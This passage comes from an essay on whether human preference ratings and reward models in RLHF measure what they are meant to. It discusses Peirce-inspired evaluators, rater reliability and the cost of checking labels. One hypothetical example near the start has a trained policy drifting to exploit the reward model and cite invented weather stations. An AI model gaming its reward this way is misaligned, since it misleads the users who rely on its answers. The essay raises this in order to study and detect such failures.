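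**Drift in a trained policy.** This check needs new answers, since no test on a fixed set can rule out every unwanted effect of training. The developer trains a policy on the scores and compares its answers to questions about altitude before and after. If the penalty strength β is 0.5, a score gap of 1.2 multiplies the odds of formal English by 11, so a policy that used it half the time would end up using it 92% of the time. The reward model caused that change, and the developer could predict it from the wording check. If the policy also starts to cite invented weather stations, which appeared in none of the test pairs, the failure is between score and policy, because training has led the policy to answers on which nobody had tested the score.

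A real test would repeat these checks on many topics. It would also need many votes on each pair, because even 100 leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

### Two evaluators based on Peirce

Two systems from 2026 build Peirce's categories into their evaluators. Both are designed to assess meaning separately from appearance, though neither is a reward model for chatbot answers.

*On Semiotic-Grounded Interpretive Evaluation of Generative Art* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) describes SemJudge, which decides which of two AI-generated images better conveys the intention behind a prompt. For example, someone who asks for an image "in the spirit of Guernica" probably doesn't want a copy of Picasso's painting. SemJudge uses a language model that can process images to break the prompt and each image into meaningful parts. For each part, the model records the sign, the object and the interpretant,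 and links them to particular words or areas of the image. The result is a graph of how the parts contribute to the whole, which the model uses to choose between the images.

The test set has 1,870 comparisons, and the right answer for each is the majority choice of an expert panel. The table shows agreement with the experts on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would give.

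| Evaluator | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| PickScore, a model of people's image preferences | 0.20 |
| ArtCoT, a method for analyzing artistic form, with Qwen 9B | 0.29 |
| Qwen 9B, judging without a graph | 0.48 |
| SemJudge with Qwen 9B | 0.53 |
| SemJudge with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.75 |
| Majority of non-experts | 0.79 |

SemJudge keeps most of its lead over ArtCoT without the graph. In the experiment that isolated the graph's effect, adding it raised agreement with the experts from 0.48 to 0.55, which means SemJudge chose the image they preferred about 77% of the time instead of 74%. A more complex graph reached only 0.51. Jiang and Chen didn't test an equally detailed graph without Peirce's three categories, so the small gain may come from analyzing the images piece by piece rather than from the categories.

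Another result supports the theory better. Four other evaluators agreed with the experts more often on images that conveyed meaning mainly through resemblance than on images that relied on symbols or context. SemJudge showed no such pattern, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

Zangari and Picca's system compares how texts present the same expression, such as "Venus". It hides the word and uses a language model to represent what the context suggests belongs there. It does the same for related things in the text, such as the sun, and records where they lie relative to the meaning of "Venus". The system then compares the texts with a reference set, the anchor. *Fidelity* is the share of the tested texts' content that the anchor supports, and *coverage* is the share of the anchor's content that the tested texts include. Texts that discuss only the planet could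 have high fidelity but low coverage if the anchor also discusses the goddess.

In one test, Zangari and Picca replaced some of the anchor's content so that both scores should have been about 0.75. Their system gave 0.74 and 0.77. Earlier methods that represent each text as a single point, including MAUVE, still gave high scores, so they largely missed the change. All of these methods gave high scores to paraphrases, so the new system's improvement was in sensitivity to meaning.

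The researchers have not yet compared the scores with human judgments. Three language models rated a sample of the texts, and their ratings had rank correlations of 0.67 with fidelity and 0.53 with coverage.

Zangari and Picca stress that the anchor is a point of view, not the truth. If the anchor texts gave water's boiling point on Everest as 100 °C, an answer that repeated this error could have high fidelity. The system might also fail the sensitivity check. It hides words to depend less on exact wording, so it could represent two sentences that differ only in the temperature almost identically.

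### Does semiotics add anything?

Researchers can recommend most of this without mentioning signs. Construct validity, a long-standing concern in measurement theory, is whether a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this idea to ratings of AI answers. They expect genuine preferences to remain stable over time and when the question is reworded, to predict what people do, and to fit with their related attitudes.

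Some ratings are clearly unreliable. One person in the PRISM dataset rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In a dataset of ratings of harmful requests, Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a similar audit. The audit first checks whether researchers can measure the relevant features reliably, then whether the features form a coherent construct, and finally whether they differ where the theory predicts.

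| Idea from semiotics | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|
| Dynamic object | The construct, such as how well an answer informs the reader |
| Immediate object | The definition of the construct in the instructions |
| Index label | Validation against an outcome |
| Interpretant | How the rater understands the question |

Causal inference gives the reasons for testing invariance and sensitivity. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the true reward depends only on the question and the features that determine quality, and that this relationship would stay the same with different raters. If so, a reward model should be sensitive to those features and invariant to everything else.

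In the Everest case, many of the labels would change if mountaineers replaced the original raters. The causal diagram is therefore useful only after somebody has decided that the true reward concerns the temperature and not the vote. Semiotics makes that decision hard to overlook, but so does a careful definition of the construct.

The idea of a chain of signs is more distinctive. It separates three possible errors: answer B can be wrong about Everest, a label can be wrong about B, and a score can be wrong about how raters would label B. A measurement specialist could also define a separate construct for each step, but Peirce's theory naturally describes the process this way.

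Semiotics also draws attention to how raters interpret the criteria. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that repeating a question won't reveal that a rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", because that rater will answer consistently. They recommend interviewing raters about the criteria or checking statistically whether groups use them differently. Peirce's theory probably also supports interviewing raters.

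In practice, theories of reference mostly help by prompting developers to ask what each label or score is about, who interprets it, and what connects it to the thing it is about. None of these works tests whether developers who ask these questions write better instructions than those who follow ordinary survey methods.

### Contested outcomes, cost and paternalism

The right outcome is easy to name for a question about boiling points but much harder for one about a disputed law. Coyne recommends splitting such ratings into separate parts. People with legal knowledge should judge whether an answer describes the law correctly, and disagreement in their ratings is a warning sign. A representative sample should judge whether the tone is offensive. Disagreement there is part of the result, so if 60% find the tone offensive, the label should record 60% instead of a simple yes. It may be up to the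 public to decide whether the chatbot should take a side at all.

This doesn't settle who divides up the questions. Coyne also argues that raters can have authority only if they are representative of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions, which developers seldom do explicitly. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) reviewed OpenAI's public documents since 2017 and found that the documents disclose too little about RLHF to evaluate it meaningfully from different points of view. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no open model has yet been released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it.

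Outcome labels require many readers. At 80 readers per answer, labeling 100 close pairs would take 16,000 readers. Checking the ratings as a whole would take far fewer. A developer could randomly give each reader either the answer raters preferred or the one they rejected, spreading readers across many pairs. About 160 readers in total would then be enough to detect an average difference between 80% and 60%. This would show whether the answers raters prefer generally help readers more, but not which labels are wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly suggest repeating a small subset of questions to check consistency, and leave open how much checking is enough.

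Naming an outcome can also seem paternalistic, because a developer who rewards only what readers learn may override their wish for something short or friendly. This objection is fairly easy to answer for the Everest question, since someone who asks for a boiling point presumably wants the right one. It is harder to answer when people don't state their goal, as when someone describes a bad day and may want comfort more than advice.

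A vague question doesn't avoid the problem, because raters then supply their own goals. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their ratings when they believed the ratings would train an AI system. Sometimes they overrode their own judgment to teach the system what they considered good norms. Developers could collect one label for what raters like and another for what readers learn. Where the two labels conflict, developers could let users choose the length and tone of an answer without rewarding the chatbot for getting the facts wrong.
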